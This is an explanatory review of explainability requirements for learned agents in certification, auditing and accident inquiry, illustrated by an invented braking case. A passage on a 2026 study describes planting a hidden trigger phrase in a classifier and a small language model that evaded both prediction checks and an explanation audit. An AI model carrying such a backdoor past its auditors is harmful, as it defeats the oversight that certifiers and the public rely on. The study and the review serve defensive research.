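# Explanation as a requirement for auditing, accountability and safety checking of learned agents

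## What is a learned agent, and what counts as an explanation of one?

A learned agent is a computer system that acts in an environment step by step, following a rule produced by training rather than written by a programmer. Examples include driving systems, some experimental flight controllers and language-model agents that operate other software. Where a wrong action can kill or injure, many researchers and some regulators want an explanation as well as a good record, so that certifiers, operators and accident investigators can find out why the system acts as it does. Machine-learning researchers have developed methods for explaining trained systems, but much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineers and lawyers, who had ways of approving and investigating machines long before machines could learn.

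### Agents, policies and weights

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken in it. In the notation of Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, this is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s, a)$ the reward, a number that scores the action, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A policy $\pi$ gives the action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning is a search, by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t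 \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

For a driving agent, a state might include the car's speed, the wetness of the road and the position of everyone nearby. The actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the transition probabilities represent physics and other people's behaviour. In practice, the agent must act on a partial observation of the state (its cameras cannot see behind a parked van, for example). The same terms apply when developers train a policy to imitate recorded human choices.

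People write a learned agent's reward function but not its policy, which the agent learns through training. Suppose a self-driving car loses 1,000 points for a collision and earns one point for each metre of progress. An auditor who reads those numbers knows what training rewarded, but not what the car will do in a situation that rarely came up in training.

In a small problem, the policy can be a table with one row per state. Driving has far too many states for that, so developers approximate the policy with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on numbers called weights. There are often millions of weights, and training adjusts them. A programmer could instead write a rule that brakes the car if the time to collision falls below two seconds. A reviewer can read that rule, trace it to a requirement and ask the programmer why the threshold is two seconds and not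 three. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group that included engineers from aircraft, rail and car companies, instructions essentially determine what classical software does, while data determine what a learned component does. The paper draws this contrast for supervised learning, which works from labelled examples, but it also applies to policies. No particular weight in the network is the braking rule, and the same weights may take part in steering, braking and everything else.

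Qing and colleagues conclude that even experts cannot understand how such an agent perceives its environment or why it picks an action. This is slightly overstated, since researchers can now identify some of the internal features that trained networks use. The main obstacle is understanding the network rather than getting access to it. Sheh and Monteath (2018) observe in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that anyone with access can print out every weight and activation, and that in a trivial sense the printout explains the decision completely. But for any problem of real size, the printout is useless to a human reader.

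The demand for explanations is older than this difficulty. Sheh and Monteath trace it to expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could show which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks had no such rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from them. Interest grew sharply in the late 2010s with an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The programme began with a fairly narrow focus on supervised learning and widened to other tasks. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with prompting the work on explaining agents. They considered 92 candidate papers. Saulières (2025), in a survey of the same title, reviewed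 more than 250, though with broader criteria. Despite this growth, Qing and colleagues found no standard definition of explainable reinforcement learning, and Saulières found no consensus on how to classify its methods.

### Kinds of explanation, and one braking decision

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) offers a usable starting point in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It treats explainability as a capability and an explanation as the information itself, which should be understandable, reliable and relevant, with detail and timing suited to the person receiving it. This leaves much open, as an invented example helps to show.

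A car controlled by a neural-network policy is travelling at 50 km/h along a wet street in the evening. A pedestrian stands at the kerb beside a parked van. The car brakes hard, and a motorcyclist behind runs into it.

A local explanation covers a single action, such as why the car braked at that moment. A global explanation covers the whole policy, including when it brakes hard in general and whether there are conditions in which it ought to brake and doesn't. Saulières adds a target between them, the sequence of interactions, which here might be the ten seconds in which the car approached the van without slowing. Even a good local explanation of what the car did on the wet street gives a certifier very little information about how it would behave in snow.

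The form of the policy also affects what kind of explanation is available. If the policy were a small decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no tests, an engineer could explain the action by following the branch that ended in "brake". Researchers call such a model transparent, or intrinsically interpretable. With a neural network, the engineer needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. This might be a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions that most influenced the action, or a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. Among the works on interpretable policies that Saulières catalogued, 54 build a policy that people can read directly and 34 build a surrogate. Milani and colleagues point out that a surrogate explains the approximation rather than the original policy, which still drives the car. Sheh and Monteath separate explanations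 that identify which inputs mattered from explanations of how the system used them, and a saliency map does only the first. For example, a bright patch over the pedestrian does not tell the engineer whether the network would have braked for an empty pavement.

(The word "post-hoc" causes some confusion between fields. EASA applies it to any explanation of a single output, whereas the machine-learning surveys apply it to any explanation produced after training, including one of the whole policy.)

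Explanations also differ in who issues them. The engineer who replays the recording and runs tests on it produces an explanation about the agent. A message on the dashboard, "slowing for pedestrian", is an explanation by the agent, or self-explanation. So is the reasoning trace that a language-model agent writes before it acts. Nothing guarantees that a self-explanation comes from privileged access to the decision. Milani and colleagues describe methods that learn from pairs of actions and human-written explanations to put an agent's behaviour into words. A dashboard message made that way would record what a person might have said in the circumstances. Sheh and Monteath reserve "introspective" for explanations whose content comes from the process that made the decision, and call the rest post-hoc rationalisation, with a continuum between the two.

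Suppose the engineer edits the pedestrian out of the recording and the policy still brakes. She then restores the pedestrian and removes the reflection of a shop sign from the wet road, and the policy does not brake. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it captures what determined the action, so the dashboard message was plausible but unfaithful. A company that believed the message would retrain the policy on pedestrians and leave its response to reflections unfixed.

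Sheh and Monteath argue that this is hard to avoid because infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through a single point, and only one of them matches the process that produced the decision. The person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it matches that process or is a rationalisation. In general, the only way to find where a rationalisation departs from the system's real behaviour is to test it case by case. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible but invalid explanations may increase trust in an agent without justifying it.

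Sheh and Monteath accept that a service robot's owner may be better off with an explanation that is easy to accept than with the true one, provided it fits what the robot does where people are likely to see it. They don't extend this allowance to explanations used for correcting faults, predicting the behaviour of critical systems, or compliance and accountability. Faithfulness is not enough by itself either, since the printout of weights is completely faithful but a person can't use it. For safety purposes, an explanation has to be true at a level of abstraction that a person can use, which is much harder than meeting either condition alone.

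### Audit, verification, validation, certification, accountability

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for this vocabulary, defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about an object and evaluating it objectively against specified requirements. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit. The object can be a product, a process or a management system, so an auditor may approve a company's handling of training data without asking why the company's car braked. EASA's notion of auditability is similar. Assessors must be able to examine the algorithms, data and design processes, and logs and traceable records help them do so.

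Verification and validation address different failures. In NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), verification provides objective evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, and validation adds evidence that it solves the right problem and satisfies its intended use. EASA summarizes the two as whether we built the item right and whether we built the right item. Suppose the car's only braking requirement is to stop in time whenever a person is in its lane. The car could pass verification every time and still brake for reflections, because the requirement doesn't cover them. Finding that gap is part of validation. Formal verification is narrower and stronger than ordinary verification, since it is a mathematical proof that a precisely stated property holds for every input in a defined range.

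ISO's web page for general readers, *Conformity assessment*, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product or system meets specific requirements. A manufacturer's own statement is only a declaration, even if a hired consultant did the checking. The ISO/IEC standard lists regulators among the bodies that represent users. It does not count these bodies as independent third parties and has no term for their statements of conformity. People in aviation nonetheless speak of certification authorities. Delseny and colleagues use "certification" in a broader sense that need not involve an outside authority.

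Accountability applies to people and organisations. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper on European Union governance, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. This mostly happens after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes, and includes establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility.

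"Explain" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A manufacturer can explain its own conduct (which tests it ran, which risks it accepted, why it released the car) without being able to explain the network's action. It can also explain the reflection in excellent technical detail and still be unable to justify releasing a car that braked for one. Much of the disagreement is about whether a duty to explain the manufacturer's conduct creates a need to explain the network's action.

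### Approval, operation, inquiry

EASA names four groups who need explanations: the people who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who analyse afterwards what it did. Its concept paper deals mainly with supervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later update, but the same four groups apply equally well to learned agents. Developers and approvers both need explanations before the system enters service, the people who work with it need them during use, and analysts need them afterwards.

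| Moment | Who asks | What they need to learn | In the braking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, before use | Developers, certification authorities | How the policy behaves across its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions it is meant for, and where it fails | Will the car brake for reflections on any road it may meet? |
| Operation | Pilots, drivers, air traffic controllers; auditors of the running service | What the agent is doing and will do next; whether its behaviour still matches what the authority approved | Should I take over? Has hard braking become more common on wet evenings? |
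| Inquiry after harm | Safety investigators, maintenance staff, courts | What caused this action, and where else the same cause could act | Was it the pedestrian or the reflection, and which other cars have the fault? |

EASA puts development and post-operation under one heading because engineers, certifiers and investigators all want detailed insight into the system's inner workings, while end users want something suited to their current task. Grouping them by depth of detail is reasonable, but certifiers and investigators work from different evidence. A certifier can run the policy on as many chosen inputs as time allows, but has to reach a conclusion about situations that nobody has tried. An investigator has to explain a single past event and depends on what the car recorded.

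The driver has perhaps two seconds, so an explanation that takes longer to read does not help in that emergency, even if it is faithful. Engineers may prefer a shield, a component that blocks an action when the computed risk is too high. An auditor of the same fleet, by contrast, can spend weeks on the logs.

Investigators probably demand the most from an explanation. Sheh and Monteath hold that forensic and compliance work requires the true reason behind a decision and an account of how training produced it. In their example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features of the image misled the system and what in the training data led to the error. The second answer may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

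## Why are explanations said to be necessary for auditing and accountability?

Writers who want learned agents to be explainable usually have several reasons and don't always separate them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) covers diagnosing a failure, assigning responsibility for it and justifying decisions in law within a few sentences. These purposes require different kinds of explanation, and some may not require one at all. Four arguments recur in the literature and are given here in their simplest form.

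| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | Nobody can write down every way a complex system may go wrong. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test. | People must inspect the system's reasons to catch the rest. |
| Lost traceability | Certifiers approve software by tracing requirements to parts of the design, testing samples of similar inputs and relying on competent programmers. Training undermines all of this. | Certifiers need an explanation of the policy to fill the gap. |
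| Answering for harm | Someone must answer for the harm an agent causes. Nobody can answer for an action without knowing why it happened. | The people responsible must be able to explain the action. |
| Contesting a decision | People may challenge decisions that affect them. They cannot do so without knowing the reasons. | Affected people must receive the reasons. |

### Gaps in the specification

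Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave the best-known version of the incompleteness argument in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An engineer who is uncertain about a missile's position can quantify that uncertainty and include it in calculations. A problem statement is incomplete when it omits something that matters, so no calculation takes it into account. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Another is safety, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail.

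The braking requirement is incomplete in this sense because it leaves out reflections, and an engineer who found out why the car braked would notice the omission.

Both premises are mostly right, though random simulation can expose failures that nobody predicted only if the simulator includes wet roads and shop signs and someone can recognise the failure. The step to the conclusion is weaker. An explanation exposes a gap in the test plan only to a reader who can recognise a bad reason, so the reader must already have the knowledge that the plan lacks. A reflection is easy to recognise as a bad reason, but most reviewers would probably miss a policy that gives slightly too little weight to cyclists in low sun. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way of making such gaps visible, which seems right.

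They also argue that explanations are unnecessary if errors have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Since collision avoidance is highly safety-critical, their argument supports requiring explanations only where people understand the problem poorly, not in every safety-critical application. Two aircraft on converging paths present only a handful of variables, such as position, speed and rate of climb, while a city street presents many more.

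### What certifiers lose when a policy is learned

Classical safety engineering depends on a clear relation between inputs and outputs. In this approach, engineers can link each requirement to a particular part of the hardware or software, according to Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (homologation is official approval of a product).

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, compares the two ways of building software on the task of computing a sine. Suppose the requirement is an error below 0.005 for angles up to 90 degrees. A programmer can write

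$$\sin x \approx x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120}$$

and a reviewer can check that the error is at most $|x|^7/5040$, which is about 0.0047 at 90 degrees. The requirement traces to one line of code, and the reviewer can say what each term is for. If a developer instead trains a network on sampled angles, it may be just as accurate, but no weight in it corresponds to the requirement.

In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) note that where engineers need a neural network, they typically cannot break the requirement down into low-level ones. In driving, for example, they cannot turn "recognise a pedestrian" into a list of conditions on pixels, so they train a network instead. Locherer and colleagues call this the semantic gap. They add that engineers cannot separate one behaviour of such a system from the rest the way they can separate one function of an ordinary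 program.

Learned agents are also harder to test. Testers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that a program should treat alike, and try a few members of each. If a hand-written rule brakes whenever the time to collision is below two seconds, cases at 1.5 and 1.9 seconds run the same line of code, so passing one test is good evidence that the program will pass the other. But a neural network may act quite differently in two street scenes that look alike to a tester.

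Testers also assume that programmers write nearly correct programs and make familiar kinds of mistakes, which they call the competent programmer hypothesis. They can't rely on this assumption for rules learned from data. A competent programmer might set the braking threshold wrongly but wouldn't write a rule that brakes for the reflection of a shop sign, whereas a system could learn such a rule from data.

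Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a similar loss for language-model agents. Classical safety arguments assume known failure modes and a design that stays fixed after approval. But developers discover many of a large model's capabilities only after training it, and if a company builds its agent on another firm's model, the supplier may update that model without notice. An explanation produced before the update then describes a different system from the one in use.

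The premises are well supported, although none of the assumptions was ever perfectly true of ordinary software. But the premises don't show that explanation is necessary. Certifiers have lost their grounds for confidence, and explanation is only one possible replacement; a mathematical guarantee is another. Delseny and colleagues describe provability by design, in which engineers turn the desired property into a constraint on the learning algorithm and then prove that any model satisfying the constraint has the property.

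Monitoring is a third candidate. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a person-detection system with an indicator that trips when the system misses a person in, say, five successive frames. Engineers learn from the alarm that a claim in the safety argument no longer holds, whether or not anyone knows why the system missed the person. They would need to know the cause only later, to repair the fault.

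Current explanation methods are also a poor substitute for a trace. For example, a saliency map of one braking decision does not connect a requirement to anything. An accurate account of the whole policy would fill the gap. Certification experts interviewed in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) expected explanation methods to be more useful in development than in certification.

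### Answering for harm and contesting decisions

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) asked when society obliges a human decision-maker to explain a decision. The group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists found that the decision must have affected somebody else, that knowing whether it was wrong must have some value (usually because someone can assign blame or pay compensation), and that there must be some reason to suspect an error. No single condition is decisive, and a grave injury may justify demanding an explanation on weaker suspicion. One of their examples is an autonomous vehicle that suddenly veers off an empty road. Explaining actions only when something looks wrong takes much less work than explaining every action.

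Even then, people can sometimes answer for harm without explaining it. Under strict liability, a defendant that causes an injury is liable whatever its reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite US product liability, where a person injured through a poor design decision can recover damages regardless of how that decision was made. In the braking case, the manufacturer or its insurer could pay the motorcyclist without knowing about the reflection. But without that knowledge, the manufacturer could not decide which other cars to recall, and a court could not judge whether its engineers had been careless. So the premise that nobody can answer for an action without knowing why it happened is false for compensation, though roughly true for blame and prevention.

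The explanation that the law asks for is also more modest than a full account of the network. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say it should answer at least one of these questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases come out differently? An investigator can often answer them from outside by changing an input and running the system again. If $f$ is the system and $e_x$ is a simpler rule offered as the explanation of its decision on input $x$, the explanation is locally faithful when

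$$e_x(x') = f(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ close to } x.$$

An auditor can check this case by case and count the failures, so a regulator could require explanations to be faithful in a stated share of cases.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that such explanations are generally feasible, though sometimes onerous. This is more convincing for a loan, where income is a column in a table, than for a camera image, where somebody has to translate pixels into terms such as "pedestrian". They acknowledge that this translation is easiest when everyone knows the relevant terms in advance, but in litigation the terms often emerge only afterwards. If nobody labelled reflections in the training data, the investigator must first think of them as a possible cause. Agents are harder to explain than loan decisions because their actions affect their later inputs. Braking earlier or later changes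 what a car's camera records next, so the investigator has to simulate the rest of the street to work out what would have happened otherwise.

The designers of a computer system must decide before an accident whether anyone will be able to explain it, because the system keeps only what they set it up to store. A doctor, by contrast, can usually say later why she made a diagnosis, even if she wrote nothing down.

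The argument that people need explanations to contest decisions applies to fewer cases. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. But nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness, and its verdict may matter more to the defendant than the sentence does. People evidently accept some serious decisions without an explanation when they trust the procedure.

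Reasons are most useful to someone who can act on them, such as a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the result. A pedestrian cannot appeal against a car's failure to brake, but the argument does apply to agents when somebody uses an agent's action against a person. Suppose the insurer blames the motorcyclist for following too closely. His best defence may be that the car braked for a reflection, but the manufacturer holds the recording and the model. He needs a true account from the manufacturer, which has a strong incentive to give one that protects its own interests.

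None of the four arguments strictly requires the agent to explain itself. The incompleteness argument requires evidence about what the policy responds to, which an engineer can get from experiments. Certifiers can rely on proofs and statistics about the agent if these are strong enough. Blame and prevention require knowing what caused a particular action, but an investigator with good records may establish this better than any message from the car could. Contestation comes closest to requiring an explanation from the agent, because the person affected may receive only the agent's stated reason, but that person still needs somebody else to have checked it.

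### Explanation as evidence in an assurance case

In safety engineering, the standard place for such evidence is an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims (true-or-false statements about the system), evidence (such as test results) and arguments that connect the two. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable part of such an argument that deals with explanation.

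Their top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The engineer must define "model", "interpretable" and "context" for her case. She states whether the claim covers one network or the whole system, and whether the overall logic or single decisions will be explained. For the context, she specifies the audience, the setting and the time. She then argues that she has chosen the right method, that the explanation reaches the right people when and where they need it, and that they can understand its format. To justify the method, she must show that the explanation is of the type claimed and is faithful enough to the model.

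Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that detects retinal disease. One neural network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. The audience is retinal clinicians, who see the map alongside each diagnosis. The evidence is the map itself and the similarity of the two stages to the clinicians' own procedure. Ward and Habli argue that the explanation is faithful by definition because it is the system's actual logic.

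A clinician can inspect the map that the first network produces and reject a diagnosis based on a bad one, which is a safety benefit. But Ward and Habli acknowledge that nobody has interpreted either network. Although the two stages resemble the clinician's own, she cannot tell which part of the map produced the diagnosis, or whether the second network uses the map as she would.

For the braking car, an engineer might claim that investigators can explain any hard-braking event by editing objects out of its recording and rerunning the policy. To support this, she could plant known causes in a set of test recordings and report how often investigators found them. This would be much better evidence than a sample saliency map with a bright patch over a pedestrian, because the test could show that the method fails.

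The pattern can go wrong in several places, including the evidence that explanations are faithful. Ward and Habli cite work showing that explanations with high measured fidelity can still mislead, because they may miss causal relationships or vary sharply with small changes in the input. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) favour explanation as a basis for certification, but warn that explanations can be illusory and call for rigorous validation of them.

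The word "sufficiently" is another weak point. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions for calling a model interpretable as an open question, so the engineer and the assessor have to agree on their own threshold.

The most serious weakness is that the top claim is about interpretability, not safety. An engineer could support every part of it without showing that the car is any less likely to hit someone. To prevent this, *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes a rule that any such requirement must have a clear link to a safety outcome. Ward and Habli first ask why the project needs interpretability, but they leave a more concrete link to future work. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) examines where explanation methods can contribute to a safety case and concludes that they are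 valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. An assessor could reasonably ask which hazard the explanation makes less likely, and reject the claim if nobody can name one.

### The case for validation instead

If explanation is justified by its effect on safety, measuring safety directly may seem simpler. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should shift their emphasis from explanation to validation, meaning evidence that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They classify systems by validity and explainability, and accept a valid but opaque system where explaining it would be too burdensome. They are more concerned about a system that is explainable but not yet valid, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

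This is a good point, but it applies more to bad explanations than to explanation in general. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the accuracy of clinicians who work with AI. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel call explanation and validity complementary, and would still require developers to invest in explanation where its cost is reasonable. They leave to future research how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change, which is most of the problem for a learned agent in an open environment.

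Medicine provides the best precedent for their view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher London (2019) uses medicine's reliance on treatments with unknown mechanisms to question the demand for explainable AI. He connects that demand with earlier expert systems, whose designers wanted the causal relationships and principles of the field to justify recommendations. Doctors cannot meet that standard either when medicine lacks the causal knowledge.

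The precedent applies only partly to agents. Aspirin is tested on the kind of people who will take it, it does not change afterwards as software does with updates, and a doctor can stop the treatment. A driving policy is used on streets unlike those in its tests and acts before anybody can intervene. Blackman reviewed the medical debate in 2025 and found a compelling case against autonomous black-box systems, but not against unexplained medical AI as a whole. Most learned agents in safety-critical applications are closer to the autonomous systems.

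Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend statistical evidence where people can define good outcomes completely and can accept some bad ones while they wait for evidence, and explanation where the objectives are unclear or the inputs may be wrong. They give the example of an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. If a version that cannot explain itself makes fewer errors than one that can, requiring explanation could lead to more deaths. They add that people cannot use statistics to assign blame for a particular decision. For example, a car from a fleet with an excellent safety record may still have braked for a reflection on the wet street.

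A different objection is that institutions can make procedures accountable without opening the model. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes procedural regularity, meaning that an authority applied an announced set of rules consistently in each case. Before using a rule, an operator can publish a cryptographic commitment to it, which acts as a digital seal. The operator can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show an outsider that the sealed rule produced a given decision, without revealing the rule or anyone's private data. The paper applies this idea to the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants might suspect an official of interfering.

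For a car, the same tools could prove that the approved weights were running on the night of the crash, which an investigator would want to know and an explanation could not establish. But the approved weights may contain the fault, and Kroll and colleagues say explicitly that procedural regularity does not guarantee good rules. They also argue that deploying a system nobody can interpret is itself a design decision, so its makers must answer for it too.

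Finally, Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that humans are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons after the event, yet society still licenses them to drive and calls them as witnesses. It would be odd to refuse a safer machine for a weakness that human drivers share. However, a stricter standard is easier for machines to meet, because an investigator can rerun a car's policy with the pedestrian removed if the car stored its inputs, which is impossible with a driver's brain. People also have long experience of how drivers fail, through drink, fatigue and inattention, and very little of how networks fail. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend a similar standard for both, at least for the present.

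### Equal scores, different mechanisms

A more technical reply to the case for validation appeared in 2026. Suppose two driving policies earn the same score on test routes where pedestrians and lit shop signs always appear together. One policy brakes for pedestrians and the other for signs. No statistic from the test drives can distinguish them, but they will behave differently in a town where pedestrians and signs appear separately.

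Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a result of this kind for classifiers, which label inputs and do not act. They take a classifier with score $s(x)$, add an input $v$ that is zero in every certification example, and give it a weight $W$:

$$s'(x) = s(x) + W\,v(x).$$

As long as $v = 0$ the two classifiers agree exactly, and so does every statistic of their outputs. Once $v$ becomes 1 in service, the altered classifier goes wrong. In a numerical check with $W = 8$, the accuracy of the two in the changed conditions was 0.82 and 0.41. Shakhovska and colleagues capture the hidden difference with a fidelity score,

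$$F = 1 - D(\varphi, \varphi_0),$$

where $\varphi$ records how strongly each input affects the output, $\varphi_0$ is the same profile for a trusted reference model, and $D$ is the distance between them. The score fell from 1 to below 0.19.

The proof is valid, and it shows that good scores on one set of conditions are not enough. But $F$ measures how far a model has moved from a reference that somebody already trusts, rather than faithfulness. An explanation that correctly reported the large weight on $v$ would be completely faithful, and $F$ would still be low.

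The theorem also applies only to monitors that see outputs on the certification data. A tester who sets $v$ to 1 and reruns the classifier will find the fault without examining its internals. This is trivial when there are only a dozen or so inputs. It is far harder when the trigger is one phrase among all possible phrases, or one arrangement of a street, and access to the internals might well help in those cases.

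The experiments give the theorem mixed support. In one, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which messages on the Telegram app would be widely forwarded, and planted a rare cue in some of the training messages. As they planted more of it, the share of attempts in which an attacker could fool the classifier by adding the cue to other messages rose from 28% to 88%. Measured accuracy also rose, from 0.73 to 0.89, so an operator watching the scores would have thought the system was improving. The distance from the reference profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and its correlation with the attacker's success was 0.79. But the distance stayed below the researchers' limit of 0.20, so their explanation certificate would have passed the compromised model.

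Shakhovska and colleagues repeated the attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The planted phrase worked almost every time, and both the prediction checks and the explanation audit missed it, because the audit used clean inputs that never contained the phrase. They report this as a boundary case. The instability of the profiles was also at or above the limit for every training set size, so the same check would have rejected sound models.

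The better evidence comes from models that nobody attacked. Cutting the Telegram training set from 4,000 messages to 300 moved the profile further from the reference, from 0.13 to 0.33, but the prediction certificate still passed. When the classifier was tested on later months, the prediction certificate failed and the profile barely changed. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts, adding the explanation measure raised the predictable share of the variation in error from 57% to 67%. The two kinds of check therefore provide different information, at least for classifiers that handle one item at a time. None of the experiments involved a policy whose actions affect its later inputs.

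An auditor who accepts the theorem still has to choose between inspecting the mechanism and testing a wider range of conditions. The failed language-model audit is a reason not to rely on inspection alone, since an explanation computed on ordinary inputs can miss the same problems as a test run on those inputs.

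## What do safety rules require to be explained?

Rules that mention explainability often require documentation, monitoring or logging instead. A car company can document how it trained a network, sound an alarm when the weather leaves the approved range and store every camera frame without anyone knowing why the car braked on a wet street. The company has explained the braking only if somebody learns what caused it, or what the car would do in other conditions. Regulators tend to group all of these duties under "transparency" or "explainability", which makes it easy to overestimate how much explanation they require.

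Aviation has the most detailed text. EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, contains 19 explainability objectives (EXP-01 to EXP-19) for companies that seek approval for a machine-learning system. The first nine concern developers, certifiers and investigators, and the other ten concern the people who use the system in operation. EASA published these non-binding objectives ahead of formal rules and warns that current technology may not meet some of them.

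### Objectives for developers and certifiers

Suppose a company seeks approval for a cockpit assistant that recommends where to land when a flight has to divert. A neural network ranks the airports, and the pilot decides. EASA gives a similar example.

EXP-01 requires the company to list everyone, other than end users, who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The company can use the technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) as a checklist. TS 6254 sets out explainability goals for groups such as auditors, data providers and the people a system affects.

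Under EXP-02, the company states what each group needs from an explanation. These needs should cover at least a stronger link between inputs and outputs, the detection of bias left in the model, and the absence of unintended behaviours. The last is much harder to show than the others. An engineer may discover that the assistant favours airports that appeared often in its training data, whatever the weather, but no number of explained cases proves that there are no other unintended behaviours.

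EXP-03 requires the company to identify and document the methods that meet these needs, either for the model as a whole or for single outputs. EASA refers to methods for image-processing networks, such as saliency maps and pictures of the inputs that most activate a given part of the network. It calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research. Most of these methods would be little help with the diversion assistant, which works on fuel, weather and runway data. The objective also sets no minimum for faithfulness. A certifier could still reject a saliency map for not meeting the need stated under EXP-02, but she would have to make that argument herself.

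The next five objectives concern signals that the system produces while it runs. EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence in each output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. Such a number is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 90% of the recommendations with a confidence of 0.9 turn out to be right. EXP-05 to EXP-07 require the system to monitor its inputs, its outputs and this confidence. An engineer could write the three checks as

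$$x \in D, \qquad y \in Y, \qquad c(x) \geq \tau$$

where $x$ is the current input, $D$ the operational design domain, $y$ the output, $Y$ the range of outputs that counts as acceptable performance, $c(x)$ the confidence and $\tau$ the lowest confidence allowed. EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. If 5% of the training flights met snow and 40% of this winter's flights do, every single input may lie within $D$ while the mixture does not match what the developers assumed. EXP-08 requires the company to include the results of all this monitoring in the recorded data, and EXP-09 adds recordings for investigators.

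These signals are valuable because people can use them to judge when to doubt a system, but they don't show why it acted. The braking car could pass every check and leave nothing unusual in the log, since a wet city street in the evening is inside its domain, hard braking is a permitted output, and a network can be very confident about a reflection. Only work under EXP-02 and EXP-03 would have a chance of finding the shop sign, and EASA's methods are least settled for those objectives.

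EASA also makes explanation depend on "learning assurance", which is all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that a company has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with data it has not seen. "Without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical," according to the concept paper. A company must first establish this confidence through its data and testing, and explanation methods then support the work. This reverses the argument that certifiers need explanations because they have lost their usual grounds for confidence. EASA concedes that even the full process may leave a complex network opaque, in which case it expects the company to reduce the remaining risk by other means. An unexplained model therefore isn't automatically unacceptable.

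The strictest limit in Issue 02 currently excludes learned components where a wrong output would be most likely to kill, however well a company can explain them. Aviation authorities grade each piece of software or hardware by the harm its failure could do, from level A, for catastrophic failures, downwards. For supervised learning, EASA will initially accept no application with a learned component at level A or B, or at the equivalent levels in air traffic control. For unsupervised learning, which works from unlabelled data, EASA will accept nothing above level D.

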